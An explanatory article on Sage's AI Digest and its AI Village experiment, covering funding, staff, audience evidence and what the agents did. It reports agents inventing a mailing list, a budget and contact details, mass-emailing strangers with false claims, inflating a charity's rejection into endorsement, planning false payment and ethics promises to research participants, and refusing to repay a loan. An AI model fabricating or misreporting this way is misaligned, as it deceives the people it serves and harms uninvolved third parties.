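# AI Digest: Sage's interactive explainers of AI capabilities and the AI Village

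## What AI Digest is, who runs it and who funds it

AI Digest is a website of interactive demonstrations and short illustrated articles about what artificial intelligence can do. Sage, a small US charity, started it in October 2023. Since April 2025 the same team has also run the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models from rival companies each get a computer, share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. The team wants AI Digest to reach policymakers and the wider public because it believes that people who have seen AI systems at work will make better decisions about them.

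AI Digest's early work consisted of explainers and demos. An explainer is a short web page that describes one trend in AI with charts and real model outputs. *How Fast Is AI Improving?*, from 2023, was still the most popular explainer at the time of AI Digest's 2025 funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. A demo is a web page that lets the reader operate or watch an AI system directly. Sage made one about elections and another about AI agents.

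An AI agent is a model that acts in a loop, using tools such as a computer, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. In *How the AI Village works* (2026), Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, describes the loop. The model receives a prompt about its situation and chooses a tool, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. A server carries out the click, takes a screenshot and puts it in the next prompt. The models are the same ones people use in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The software that supplies their prompts, tools and memory is called the scaffold, and a poor scaffold can make a capable model look clumsy.

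AI Digest says it first forecasts which AI capabilities will matter most in the coming months and years, then studies those closely with outside researchers and through its own experiments, and then builds something for readers. It starts with forecasting because that was Sage's original business.

### From forecasting tools to the AI Village

Eli Lifland, Aaron Ho and Misha Yagudin founded Sage in 2022. They planned to build a forecasting platform and pay a team of skilled forecasters to answer questions that researchers cared about. The pilot went badly. Good forecasters had little time, and the founders struggled to write questions that bore on real disagreements in AI governance and would eventually have a clear answer. Lifland had come to see AI alignment as very important and crowd forecasting as a weak way to help with it, and he left full-time work at Sage that July.

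Sage then turned to tools for individuals. Quantified Intuitions, from 2022, lets people practise putting probabilities on their beliefs and gives them quick feedback. Fatebook, which Binksmith announced in July 2023, tracks a user's predictions. AI Digest followed that October, based on a concept Yagudin had developed. By June 2025 it had published ten explainers and demos, about one every two months.

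The AI Village opened on 1 April 2025 with four agents, and it soon competed with the explainers for staff time. In its 2025 appeal, AI Digest said it expected Zak Miller, one of its two builders, to spend most of the next few months on the Village. The team had more than 40 other ideas for explainers and demos but could not carry out many of them without hiring. It also warned donors that the number of releases per month would become a less useful measure, because new goals for the agents and blog posts about them would appear continuously.

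AI Digest began by publishing occasional short pieces, but by August 2026 the Village, a continuous experiment, had become its main project. Its job advertisement from that month, *Member of Technical Staff*, called the Village the team's "primary project" and sought engineers to build and study it. It mentioned writing explainers only as something a new hire who writes well might also do. In November 2026 the home page, *Interactive AI explainers*, still included the older explainers and demos, but nearly all the latest updates were about the Village: monthly highlights, guest posts and stories about individual agents. Sage also offers outsiders grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to study the Village's data and write up what they find.

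### Staff, board and advisors

AI Digest had a staff of four in August 2026. Binksmith, who earlier went by Adam Binks, left a doctorate in human-computer interaction at St Andrews to work on Sage. Miller was a philosophy professor at the University of Oklahoma and then worked at Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools. Shoshannah Tekofsky has a doctorate in data science and used to work in the games industry. In 2025 she led outreach and wrote explainers and blog posts. George Ingebretsen joined after the 2025 appeal, when the team had three people.

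They have four advisors, three of whom are Sage's founders. Lifland and Yagudin run Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, and Yagudin also helps run Arb, a research consultancy. Ho was Sage's first engineer and later went to METR, which tests what AI models can do, and then to Meta. The fourth advisor, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, advises only on the Village. Lifland and Kokotajlo coauthored *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superhuman ability within a few years.

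Sage's founders, Lifland, Yagudin and Ho, are called advisors, but the charity's 2024 tax return, republished on the website Siviq, lists them as its whole board, with Lifland as president. Each gave the charity about two hours a week. Binksmith ran Sage from day to day and signed the return, but had no vote on the board.

AI Digest promises to present the facts about AI models and let readers draw their own conclusions, but two of its four advisors have published a forecast of very fast progress. The staff lean the same way. In their 2025 appeal, they said their long-term goal was to be a trusted source "during the intelligence explosion", meaning a period in which AI speeds up its own development. One optional extra in the 2026 job advertisement is thinking it plausible that superintelligence will arrive within a decade, with transformative and potentially negative effects. These ties and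 views probably influence which capabilities the team picks out as important, but they don't make the site's charts or transcripts wrong.

### Money

The FTX Future Fund, a grant programme tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded Sage at the start. The exchange and the fund both collapsed in November 2022. Sage's revenue fell from $721,637 in 2022 to $3,975 in 2023, according to the 2023 tax return on Siviq. AI Digest began that year. Sage spent $230,053 in 2023, mostly on pay, and used its savings to cover the shortfall. It had $267,616 left at the end of the year, enough for about fourteen months at the same rate of spending.

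That changed in 2024, when Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants of $550,000 each, one for AI Digest's public explainers and demos and the other for Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions. A separate $7,275 contract paid for a set of forecasting questions about AI in 2025, with Lifland in charge. Good Ventures, the foundation that finances much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists the contract on its website as *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*.

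Sage reported revenue of $1,506,449 on its 2024 tax return, but it also entered an opening balance of zero, and the revenue figure appears to include the $267,616 left over from 2023. Excluding that sum, new income was about $1.24 million, which matches the return's total for public support plus bank interest. If Sage received both Open Philanthropy grants in full that year, they made up nearly nine-tenths of its income.

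Sage spent $698,647 in 2024 and had $807,802 in the bank at the end of the year. Almost a third of the spending, $215,866, went on legal fees, and the return has no explanation for them. Sage combined AI Digest with the forecasting tools in a single programme line, so it isn't possible to work out what AI Digest itself cost.

In spring 2025 the team sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors publicly fund charitable projects. It proposed three budgets, each covering the twelve months from May 2025.

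| Budget | Sum requested | Full-time posts | What donors would get | Marketing | Use of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | $0.8 million | 2.75 | A new explainer or demo every six to eight weeks | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Growth | $1.5 million | 4.75 | One or two major releases a month | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Ambitious growth | $2.3 million | 6.75 | Regular releases, and a team ready to explain an intelligence explosion as it happens | $100,000 | $90,000 |

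Running the Village around the clock would have cost roughly another $500,000 a year. The team strongly preferred Growth to Continuation because only a larger budget would let it hire. It had doubts about the largest budget, though, because hiring had been hard in 2024 and adding four positions in a year would probably be harder.

At the end of May 2025, AI Digest had enough money to last until about February 2026. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, expected to give $100,000 for the Village. The person handling Sage's case at Open Philanthropy had tentatively indicated that a grant might match the Continuation level or fall $100,000 to $200,000 below it. On those assumptions, AI Digest estimated its remaining gap at no more than $80,000 for Continuation and $580,000 to $780,000 for Growth.

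Individual donors announced their gifts in the comments beneath the appeal. The largest came from Kokotajlo, the Village's advisor, who gave $100,000 directly to Sage and has argued for a Village costing about $4 million a year. Joel Becker, who works on evaluating AI systems, gave $71,700 in three parts, more for scientific reasons than for public communication. At least $31,700 of that came from a budget that Manifund lets Becker hand out. Becker disclosed a friendship with Yagudin and Lifland but did not consider it a serious conflict of interest. Erik Jenner gave $25,000 and Thomas Larsen $10,000.

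Those four gifts total $206,700, and more than four-fifths of that came from an advisor and a friend of two founders. Their support is weaker evidence of the project's merit than the same sum from people with no connection to it, though people who know a small organisation well are often the first to fund it and may know things about its quality that strangers do not. Neel Nanda liked the explainers but gave only a token amount because he wanted to understand Sage's finances in more detail before giving more.

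Later in 2025, evaluators working for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, recommended funding for Sage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $170,000 in general support for Sage Future, Inc., the charity's legal name. That total includes a $20,000 advance that Sage had already reported in June. The whole recommendation came from one of the round's three groups of evaluators, the three-person "Freedom Track"; the other two recommended nothing. The fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, so the two zeros count less against Sage than they might seem to. Sage's share was about half a percent of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in the round.

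As the Village took over the team's time, it also became a main attraction for donors. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant, made before the Village existed, was for explainers and demos. In 2025 the Foresight Institute funded only the Village, and Kokotajlo's pitch was about the Village. Becker, who was less excited about the rest of AI Digest, asked Sage to set the first donation aside for the Village. Jenner also wrote about the Village. Larsen praised both the Village and the rest of AI Digest, and singled out an explainer of METR's work.

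The Village's computing costs are small compared with its staff costs. Binksmith put computing and infrastructure at around $10,000 a month in mid-2026, when more than 15 agents were working four hours each weekday. That is about $120,000 a year, more than double what the Continuation budget had set aside for all of AI Digest's use of AI models, but less than the salary of about $150,000 to $200,000 that AI Digest was offering a new engineer.

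How Sage has funded its work since early 2026 is only partly clear. If the Foresight grant arrived as expected, Tallinn's money came through in full, and none of the four gifts was already part of the reserves in May 2025, the gifts would together bring in about $457,000 beyond the $20,000 advance. At the Continuation budget's rate of spending, that would cover just under seven months after February 2026, to late September. But by August AI Digest had a bigger staff than that budget allowed for, and in November it was still publishing and offering grants to others. So Sage has probably raised a good deal more. The obvious candidate is the grant Open Philanthropy was considering in June 2025, but it is unclear whether that grant was made, and for how much.

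## Does seeing AI systems at work lead to better decisions?

AI Digest argues on its website that reading papers and reports is no substitute for exploring real interactions with a model. Someone who reads that a model got 70% of the questions right on a mathematics test still won't know what its answers look like or how it behaves when it fails.

AI Digest is intended for the part of the educated public that already follows AI, and for policy professionals in government and think tanks. In its 2025 funding appeal, the team said it hoped to influence governments, especially the US government, through the opinions of the public, the news media and experts. It also expected some officials to come across good explainers on their own. The team thought staff at AI companies might also change how their employers behave without government involvement, but it was less excited about that route.

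The team gave policymakers extra weight but chose not to make them its main audience. Its staff were not policy experts, and some people who gave feedback said a broader audience would give the team more influence on policy in the long run. Policy experts also said that Twitter was one of the best ways to reach many policymakers at once. The team said it would most likely change its choice of audience if it hired someone with policy experience, ideally in Washington.

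Four principles guide the design of the explainers and demos. Viscerality means showing instead of telling, preferably by letting readers work with model outputs themselves. Informativeness means giving readers accurate beliefs that help them predict what AI will do. Importance means focusing on the abilities likely to matter most as AI advances, such as speeding up AI research, acting independently and deceiving people. Immediacy means giving readers most of the value at the start and keeping things short. These aims can conflict, because a vivid example may be unusual and a short page has little room for the caveats that make a claim accurate.

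### The explainers and demos

AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023) lets the reader pick a type of question and compare the answers of four OpenAI models released between 2019 and 2023. The page marks each answer correct or incorrect and gives approximate training costs, which rise from $4,600 for GPT-2 to $50 million for GPT-4. The reader can then look up the models' scores on standard tests, including one of school science questions.

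Overall scores rise fairly smoothly as companies spend more on training, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. In 2021, entrants in a forecasting tournament expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach 13% in 2022 and 21% in 2023. The actual scores were about 50% and 70%. AI systems have since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad.

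Further down, the reader watches a simple agent built on GPT-4 find a weakness in a rock-paper-scissors program that lets the agent win every time. AI Digest says it picked this run because the agent succeeded, and that agents were still unreliable. The rest of the page covers biological attacks, ways around models' safeguards and proposals for regulation. So besides showing what models can do, the page describes what might go wrong and what policy experts want done about it.

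Around the start of 2025, the explainer still ended with GPT-4. In June 2025, AI Digest listed an overhaul designed to keep the page current among its most likely next projects, but did not commit to it. Anyone who relied on the original version today would correctly conclude that AI is improving but would badly underestimate what it can do now.

The agent demo shows AI taking actions rather than answering questions. According to a web directory's entry, *The AI Digest*, visitors can see agents send emails and shop online. A demo like this goes out of date quickly because it shows what agents could do when the team built it. The AI Village partly avoids this problem by showing agents at work continuously.

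AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* is mainly a page to scroll through. It opens by comparing ChatGPT in 2022, which could do coding tasks that take a person 30 seconds, with today's agents, which can do ones that take a person over fourteen hours. The figures come from METR, which calls this measure a time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs each AI agent on every task six times, then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

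So a fourteen-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent can reliably finish a fourteen-hour task, or that it works for fourteen hours. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. AI Digest gives the 50% threshold, but only after the opening claim. Its main text leaves out two of METR's warnings: that METR's human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project, and that agents do worse on messier work than on METR's tidy tasks.

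AI Digest last updated the page in March 2026 but left an old forecast in place. The page predicts that agents will do eight-hour tasks in 2027, although according to its opening lines they can already do tasks longer than fourteen hours. The forecast is based on the long-run trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. Even at that rate, starting from fourteen hours in March 2026, agents would reach 40-hour tasks early in 2027 rather than in 2028, as the page predicts.

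According to the page, the doubling time fell to four months in 2024 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The chart the explainer is based on is therefore close to the limit of what it can show.

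### Who has seen the work

In June 2025, the date of the fullest audience figures, AI Digest had about 15,000 mailing-list subscribers. Its Twitter posts had received 1.6 million impressions in twelve months, mostly after the Village and the METR explainer came out, and its Twitter following had grown from about 800 to 3,800 in two and a half months. Its Reddit posts had about a million views, though the team thought influential readers were much rarer there. TechCrunch covered the Village, and a YouTube video that featured it had 48,000 views. Binksmith later gave a long interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The AI Village*.

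AI Digest aims to improve decisions, so it matters who uses its material. The UK civil service put the agent demo and *How fast is AI improving?* into its training on advanced AI. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held a panel for congressional staffers that included a video of the team demonstrating the Village. Several courses on AI safety and governance used AI Digest's work, as did boot camps for EU policymakers. A senior White House adviser on AI followed the project on Twitter. The AI Digest home page also lists OpenAI, the US Department of Energy and the UK's technology department as places where it has readers, though the list would be accurate even if each had only one.

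foxphilip wrote *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* after looking for a basic, non-technical explainer of METR's chart for policymakers and not quite finding one. AI Digest has its own explainer of the chart, but it may not have reached foxphilip or may not have seemed right for policymakers.

The team decided not to use page views as its main measure of success. In AI Digest's hypothetical example, a White House aide uses one of its charts in a conversation with a top official, who later acts differently on an important decision. That one use could matter more than thousands of ordinary visits, and AI Digest would probably never hear about it. So the team looks for anecdotes of use, gives more weight to the important ones, and also tracks endorsements and general reach. It said it was "pretty uncertain" about this approach.

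Page views would be a poor measure of influence on policy. But anecdotes mostly come from people who liked the material, and don't show how many readers misunderstood or forgot a chart, or whether an official would have made the same decision anyway.

AI Digest could measure at least one of its aims directly. It wants readers to predict AI more accurately, and Sage already makes tools for recording and scoring predictions. The team could randomly assign readers to make forecasts either before or after seeing an explainer, then compare the two groups' accuracy. The 2025 appeal lists no such results.

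### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested whether information about AI or experience of it changes people's views. None of the experiments described here used AI Digest's explainers or the Village, but some are relevant to AI Digest's preference for demonstrating AI rather than describing it.

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv followed more than 1,500 US workers on an online job platform in 2023. A human manager or an algorithm assigned each worker the task of rating short expert comments, which were mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. Several days later the workers answered a survey about using AI in decisions such as parole and food aid. King's College London reported in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) that working under an algorithm affected people's job satisfaction and performance but not their views on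 policy. Reading the comments did change those views, even among people who had started with the opposite opinion.

Favourable comments shifted support by only about 0.04 points on the study's standardised scale, but experience of being managed by an algorithm didn't shift it. This counts somewhat against AI Digest's premise, although being managed by an algorithm is quite different from exploring what a model can do.

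In a closer test of hands-on use, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in the UK use generative AI for *Rage Against the Machine?*. Those people became more positive about the technology and felt no more at risk from it themselves, but they also gave more support to progressive social policy. Using AI can therefore affect people's political views even if it doesn't make them more worried about AI. The result may be out of date, because the experiment took place in mid-2023, when tools like ChatGPT were still new (University of St.Gallen, *Does AI change what people expect from government*).

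Messages about the speed of AI progress resemble the METR explainer more closely. In a study of 2,440 US adults, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. According to UC Merced's summary, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the messages taken together made people more concerned about unemployment but didn't change support for policies such as universal basic income or limits on automation. The earlier dates generally didn't cause more concern than the later ones. This suggests that the middle of AI Digest's theory of change may not hold, since readers can accept that AI is moving fast and still want the same policies as before.

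*Effective AI Outreach*, a post that calls for a mass movement on AI safety, reports a more encouraging result from a pilot with 100 participants. Short explainers raised both their concern about AI and their support for regulation. The sample is small, and the person who ran the pilot was already arguing for more outreach.

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss 2026) describes a larger trial, registered in June 2026, with a planned 1,500 participants. Each will watch a short video about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or, in the control group, an unrelated idea from economics. The researchers will then compare the groups' views on AI regulation, among other things. They had posted no results when they registered the trial. All of these studies measure opinions. None tried to test whether people with more hands-on knowledge of AI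 go on to make better decisions, which is harder to do.

### Kokotajlo's case for the Village and the objections to it

Kokotajlo, the Village's advisor, hopes for a much bigger change than a survey experiment could detect. In *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), he compares the Village to a row of pictures that successive versions of an image generator made from the same prompt. Anyone can see the progress much more clearly by looking along the row than by reading revenue figures or test scores. The Village could make the progress of AI agents visible in the same way.

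The political argument starts from the view that the "main remaining source of hope" is for people outside the AI companies to realize what is happening in time. Kokotajlo expects them to draw some fairly obvious conclusions: that nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident of controlling smarter ones, that even if someone does control them, that power may rest with a few executives or a head of government, and that ending the race to superintelligence would reduce both dangers. As more people paid attention, they would uncover more evidence, which would draw in more people.

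The argument depends on viewers drawing those conclusions, and they may draw others. The British participants who used generative AI liked it more afterwards. Tekofsky has some evidence for the earlier step, that the Village gets people's attention. People with no particular interest in AI mostly told the team that the Village made the technology finally feel real. But this is a staff member's summary of informal reactions, and people who feel that AI is real could still hold almost any view about what to do.

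Kokotajlo guessed that AI safety donors should give the Village about $4 million a year. Kokotajlo called this a couple of percent of their spending, but it is 4% of the roughly $100 million Kokotajlo estimated they spend. Kokotajlo later said that the figure wasn't a strong view, and that personal donations might go elsewhere once the Village had $400,000 a year for computing, enough to run four agents continuously. The smaller sum is easier to defend because it pays for something specific. Kokotajlo also acknowledged being biased, because the Village was largely Kokotajlo's own idea, which Sage heard in August 2024.

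Readers of the pitch raised several objections in the comments, including that the project would add to AI hype. Kokotajlo had argued that AI companies already have plenty of hype, so a little more would do little harm. But one commenter argued that the public hardly needs another flashy demonstration, because companies already work hard on them and people can see ChatGPT improving every year. Unlike a company demonstration, though, the Village also shows the agents failing, for hours at a time.

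That difference may disappear as agents improve. Another commenter expected that once agents worked well, company demonstrations would make the Village obsolete, at least for raising awareness. Kokotajlo replied that the agents should then do things that no startup would choose for a product demo, such as making difficult ethical decisions or examining their own values.

Showing failure also has a drawback. The same commenter thought most people see only a snapshot of AI and don't project it forward. If they see an agent lose track of its own Google Docs, they may decide that agents are useless and therefore harmless. The row of pictures persuades only people who see more than one of them, so the comparison works for regular followers of the Village but not for someone who sees a single viral clip.

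Kokotajlo later replied that if the Village leads people to expect slower progress, they may be right to. The worry was that a poor scaffold, models not trained to use it, and agents that get in each other's way could all make AI look weaker than it is. If so, the Village would fail to meet AI Digest's own standard of informativeness.

The agents' charm worried even some supporters. Kokotajlo, who had never meant the Village to be a frightening demonstration, expected many viewers to find the agents adorable and some to conclude that putting much more powerful versions in charge would be fine. Simeon, a commenter who thought the Village clearly worth funding, asked the team to set less cute goals and report darker behaviour such as cheating. A team member replied that they had seen some cheating and self-serving false claims, but that the agents had mostly been cooperative and that this was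 what the team had reported. Months later another commenter called the Village "just too lovable" and said viewers ended up rooting for the agents and thinking them mostly harmless.

If the agents are friendly most of the time, making them look sinister would mislead people. But the choice of goal affects what viewers see. Simeon pointed out that raising money for charity is an unusually kind goal, and that giving every agent the same goal removes most reasons for conflict. AI Digest can address this objection without slanting its reports by giving the agents goals that tempt them to behave badly or set them against each other. The team member who replied liked the idea of having the agents make as much money as possible.

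The last objection concerned other uses for the money. A commenter who advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, pointed to a passage where Kokotajlo imagines the Village's agents campaigning for a pause in AI development. The commenter argued that if the Village's value lies in such campaigning, donors should pay for campaigning directly. As a test, the commenter suggested asking grassroots advocates how much they would pay for a fun demonstration of agents.

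Kokotajlo answered that the campaigning agents were only one of many things that might happen. He asked whether the critic would also cut funding for METR, arguing that people would probably learn about as much from the Village as from METR over the next few years. He conceded that the project might distract from more obvious work, but did not take up the proposed test.

Media can move the public, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues with examples such as *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary on climate change. But *An Inconvenient Truth* told its audience what to be alarmed about, while AI Digest promises to let readers draw their own conclusions. A donor whose only aim is a pause in AI development would probably do better to fund campaigners. The case for the Village has to rest more on what people can learn from it,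 which is how Kokotajlo defended it.

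## How the AI Village works and what its agents have done

Each agent in the AI Village has a Google account with email, a GitHub account for storing code, and its own Linux computer, where it can install any software. In principle, it can do anything a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

Binksmith explains that each prompt has three parts. AI Digest's staff write the first, which describes the agent's situation, goal and tools. The second is the agent's memory, which the agent writes itself. The third records recent group chat messages and the agent's latest actions and reasoning. The model replies with one action at a time, and the next prompt includes the result.

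A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and hours of clicks and messages would eventually exceed the limit. So about every 40 actions, the agent gets a prompt to write down what to keep. The note goes at the end of its memory, and the agent starts a new session without the rest of its recent history. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to shorten it, though the staff don't allow very short rewrites because too much would be lost. The memory carries over from one goal to the next. An agent can also ask a question about a range of past dates, and another AI will read the chat transcript and answer.

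Agents still forget things. One may forget that it has a Twitter account and never post again. Distortion is harder to notice than loss. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village's daily runs as an outside observer, argues in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that repeated summaries keep an agent's conclusions but lose the doubts that went with them. Tekofsky (2026) gives an example in *More capable AI, less money raised*. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on a social network for AIs were talking in circles, and noted which threads to avoid. After it shortened its memory, the note had become a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

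The staff usually set a new goal each Monday in a chat message, and they include a reminder of it in every prompt. For most goals, the agents cooperate or work in parallel. For others, they compete or choose what to do themselves. As of June 2026, the staff sent perhaps one to four more messages during the week to deal with technical faults, clear up reasonable confusion about the scaffold, or redirect agents that had misread the goal. They often let the agents stray to see how far they would go.

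In the first months, viewers could post in the group chat too. They helped the agents, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. The staff closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025 because newer models could manage without help and the staff wanted to see what the agents would do by themselves.

The Village began with four agents: two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The staff add new models from the leading companies as they come out, and rarely remove one unless its maker shuts it down. The agents first worked two hours each weekday. AI Digest's timeline records increases to three hours in July 2025 and four in October. They still worked four hours a day in mid-June 2026, but were soon working longer. AI Digest's *OpenStag Addons*, a summary of the week of 29 June, quotes an agent that had worked from 9:01 a.m. to 4:34 p.m.

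In August 2026, Kozobarich said the Village had 27 agents working eight hours a day. That is 216 agent-hours a day, 27 times as many as at the start. By late summer the team was also running a side Village of 11 agents that was open to people. The staff usually split the main Village's chat into two rooms to keep it manageable, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest.

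### The fundraisers of 2025 and 2026

The Village's first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium over 30 days, running for about two hours a day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly the most effective agent. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public and sent out a press release. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the staff couldn't work out, and Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot.

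A year later the staff set the same goal for stronger models, this time with no viewers in the chat. The agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders, about a quarter of the earlier total, from 17 donors. They still produced a lot of material. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a summary by a Claude model, lists a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, a trivia game and a memory game about medical supplies.

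Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less excited to follow along. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025, when they could talk to the agents and help them. Agents were also less novel by 2026, because many people were using them at work.

The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, continuing the previous week's interactions with agents outside the Village. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. On Twitter, where human donors might have seen the campaign, GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds the year before.

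A mistaken belief about the 2025 fundraiser and new limits on contacting people probably also held the total down. For weeks the agents believed that the 2025 fundraiser had made only $232, a figure from one agent's old page, so they thought they had already beaten it. Binksmith corrected them in mid-April, when they had raised $300. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, a post written during the campaign, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) quotes Binksmith's order limiting contact: "No unsolicited outreach to humans." Even within those limits, according to Kozobarich, the agents put more effort into proving that the campaign was genuine than into reaching possible donors.

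So much changed between the two campaigns that the fall from $1,984 to $510 is poor evidence about whether models have become better or worse at fundraising. Viewers also supplied much of the money and some of the ideas in 2025, so that year's total does not reflect the agents' ability alone. But the 2026 campaign suggests that agents can now make publicity material far more easily than they can find people who want to see it.

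### A park event, a survey and a plea for help

The agents' second goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco, listened to the story and voted on how it should continue. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, the agents sent only eight emails to venues in 26 days and relied on a budget that OpenAI's o3 had made up. One venue turned out to cost $7,500. The staff eventually told them to give up on venues and pick a park.

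Then o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contents, although people in the chat repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own inbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the staff's helpdesk. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky estimates that the search wasted more than eight hours and blames the agents' habit of agreeing with one another.

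The agents got people to the park with human help. The staff provided someone to livestream the event, and Larissa Schiavo, who volunteered after Sonnet asked on Twitter for a host, read the story aloud.

In September 2025 the agents' goal was to design, run and write up an experiment on people. They decided to study how far people trust recommendations from AI. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes an early plan by Claude Opus 4.1 with 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants. The agents had no money for this, and the staff worried that the agents would mislead participants by promising payment, confidentiality and ethics approval. The staff persuaded them to drop those promises in three messages.

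The agents recruited 39 people in 30 hours over two weeks. On the last day they discovered that the results were useless for their purpose. The survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which was supposed to determine which version of the experiment that person would get. But according to AI Digest's summary of the goal, the agents had never built the step that assigned people to versions, so they had no control group for comparison.

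In a summer 2025 contest to earn the most from an online merchandise shop, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept missing the buttons it tried to click. It recorded the misses in its memory as system faults, so it expected the next miss to be a fault too. It became convinced that it was trapped and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Tekofsky says it needed what may be the first mental health intervention for an AI.

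The problem behind the plea began with poor aim and a wrong diagnosis that stayed in memory, though the plea reads like distress. A fresh copy of the model might have behaved differently. The idea that the computers were faulty also spread to other agents. During the human experiment, o3 spent nearly all its time on a list of 26 supposed bugs, which it had started because of Gemini's complaints.

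### What newer models do

Models that arrived in late 2025 were better at staying on task. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals for spreadsheets or invented resources, as o3 regularly did, and that Gemini 3 Pro got through setbacks without expressing distress. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing 15 games in a chess tournament and making 18 exhibits for an online museum, compared with Sonnet's eight of each. These counts don't measure quality, but Opus 4.5 also gained 98 subscribers in a week of writing a blog.

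The new models also behaved oddly. When the goal was to empty its inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. In the chess tournament, only agents that used the chess program Stockfish to choose their moves won by checkmate. Agents also tended to become less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks.

By the summer of 2026, the strongest agents could divide a fairly complicated office job among themselves. In the week of 29 June, they took turns playing a client while the others acted as assistants. One client was the owner of a print studio planning an anniversary festival on a budget of $9,500. GPT-5.5 caught an error in the supplier costs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an introductory essay. Gemini 3.5 Flash made up a street address, a contact email and a claim that a shop had a certain paper in stock, but the other agents caught all three.

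That is a clear improvement on the four-day search for the mailing list, although the account comes from another AI-written summary, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. Other work that week is harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,000 short essays in one working day, or about one every 27 seconds. Binksmith says the agents now produce so much that the staff can report only a fraction of it and miss much of the rest.

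Newer agents can still talk one another into a mistake. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reconstruction by the viewer floomf2653 from the Village's recordings, describes a dispute on Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. On the morning of 6 August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was working out how to repay a loan it had taken out there. That afternoon, someone broke into its account and transferred most of its balance out.

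Another agent, GLM-5.2, was responsible for the agents' well-being. It described users' requests for repayment as a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 added an instruction to its memory to ignore all pressure over the loan. The next day it refused to repay, even if someone gave it the full amount. The viewer thinks GLM-5.2's warnings led to the refusal. The timing fits, but the break-in alone could have made Opus 4.6 more suspicious.

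### Emails to strangers

Some of the agents' mistakes have affected people who never chose to take part. In October 2025, when the goal was to reduce global poverty, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and emailed charities to promote it. The next month they emailed games journalists and podcast hosts to promote a word puzzle. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks and that most contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

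Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, was the only one to answer, and two of its representatives turned the agents down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, which counted as "social proof". The agents' claims grew as they sent more emails, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was using the tool around the world. Kozobarich quotes another version, in which Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

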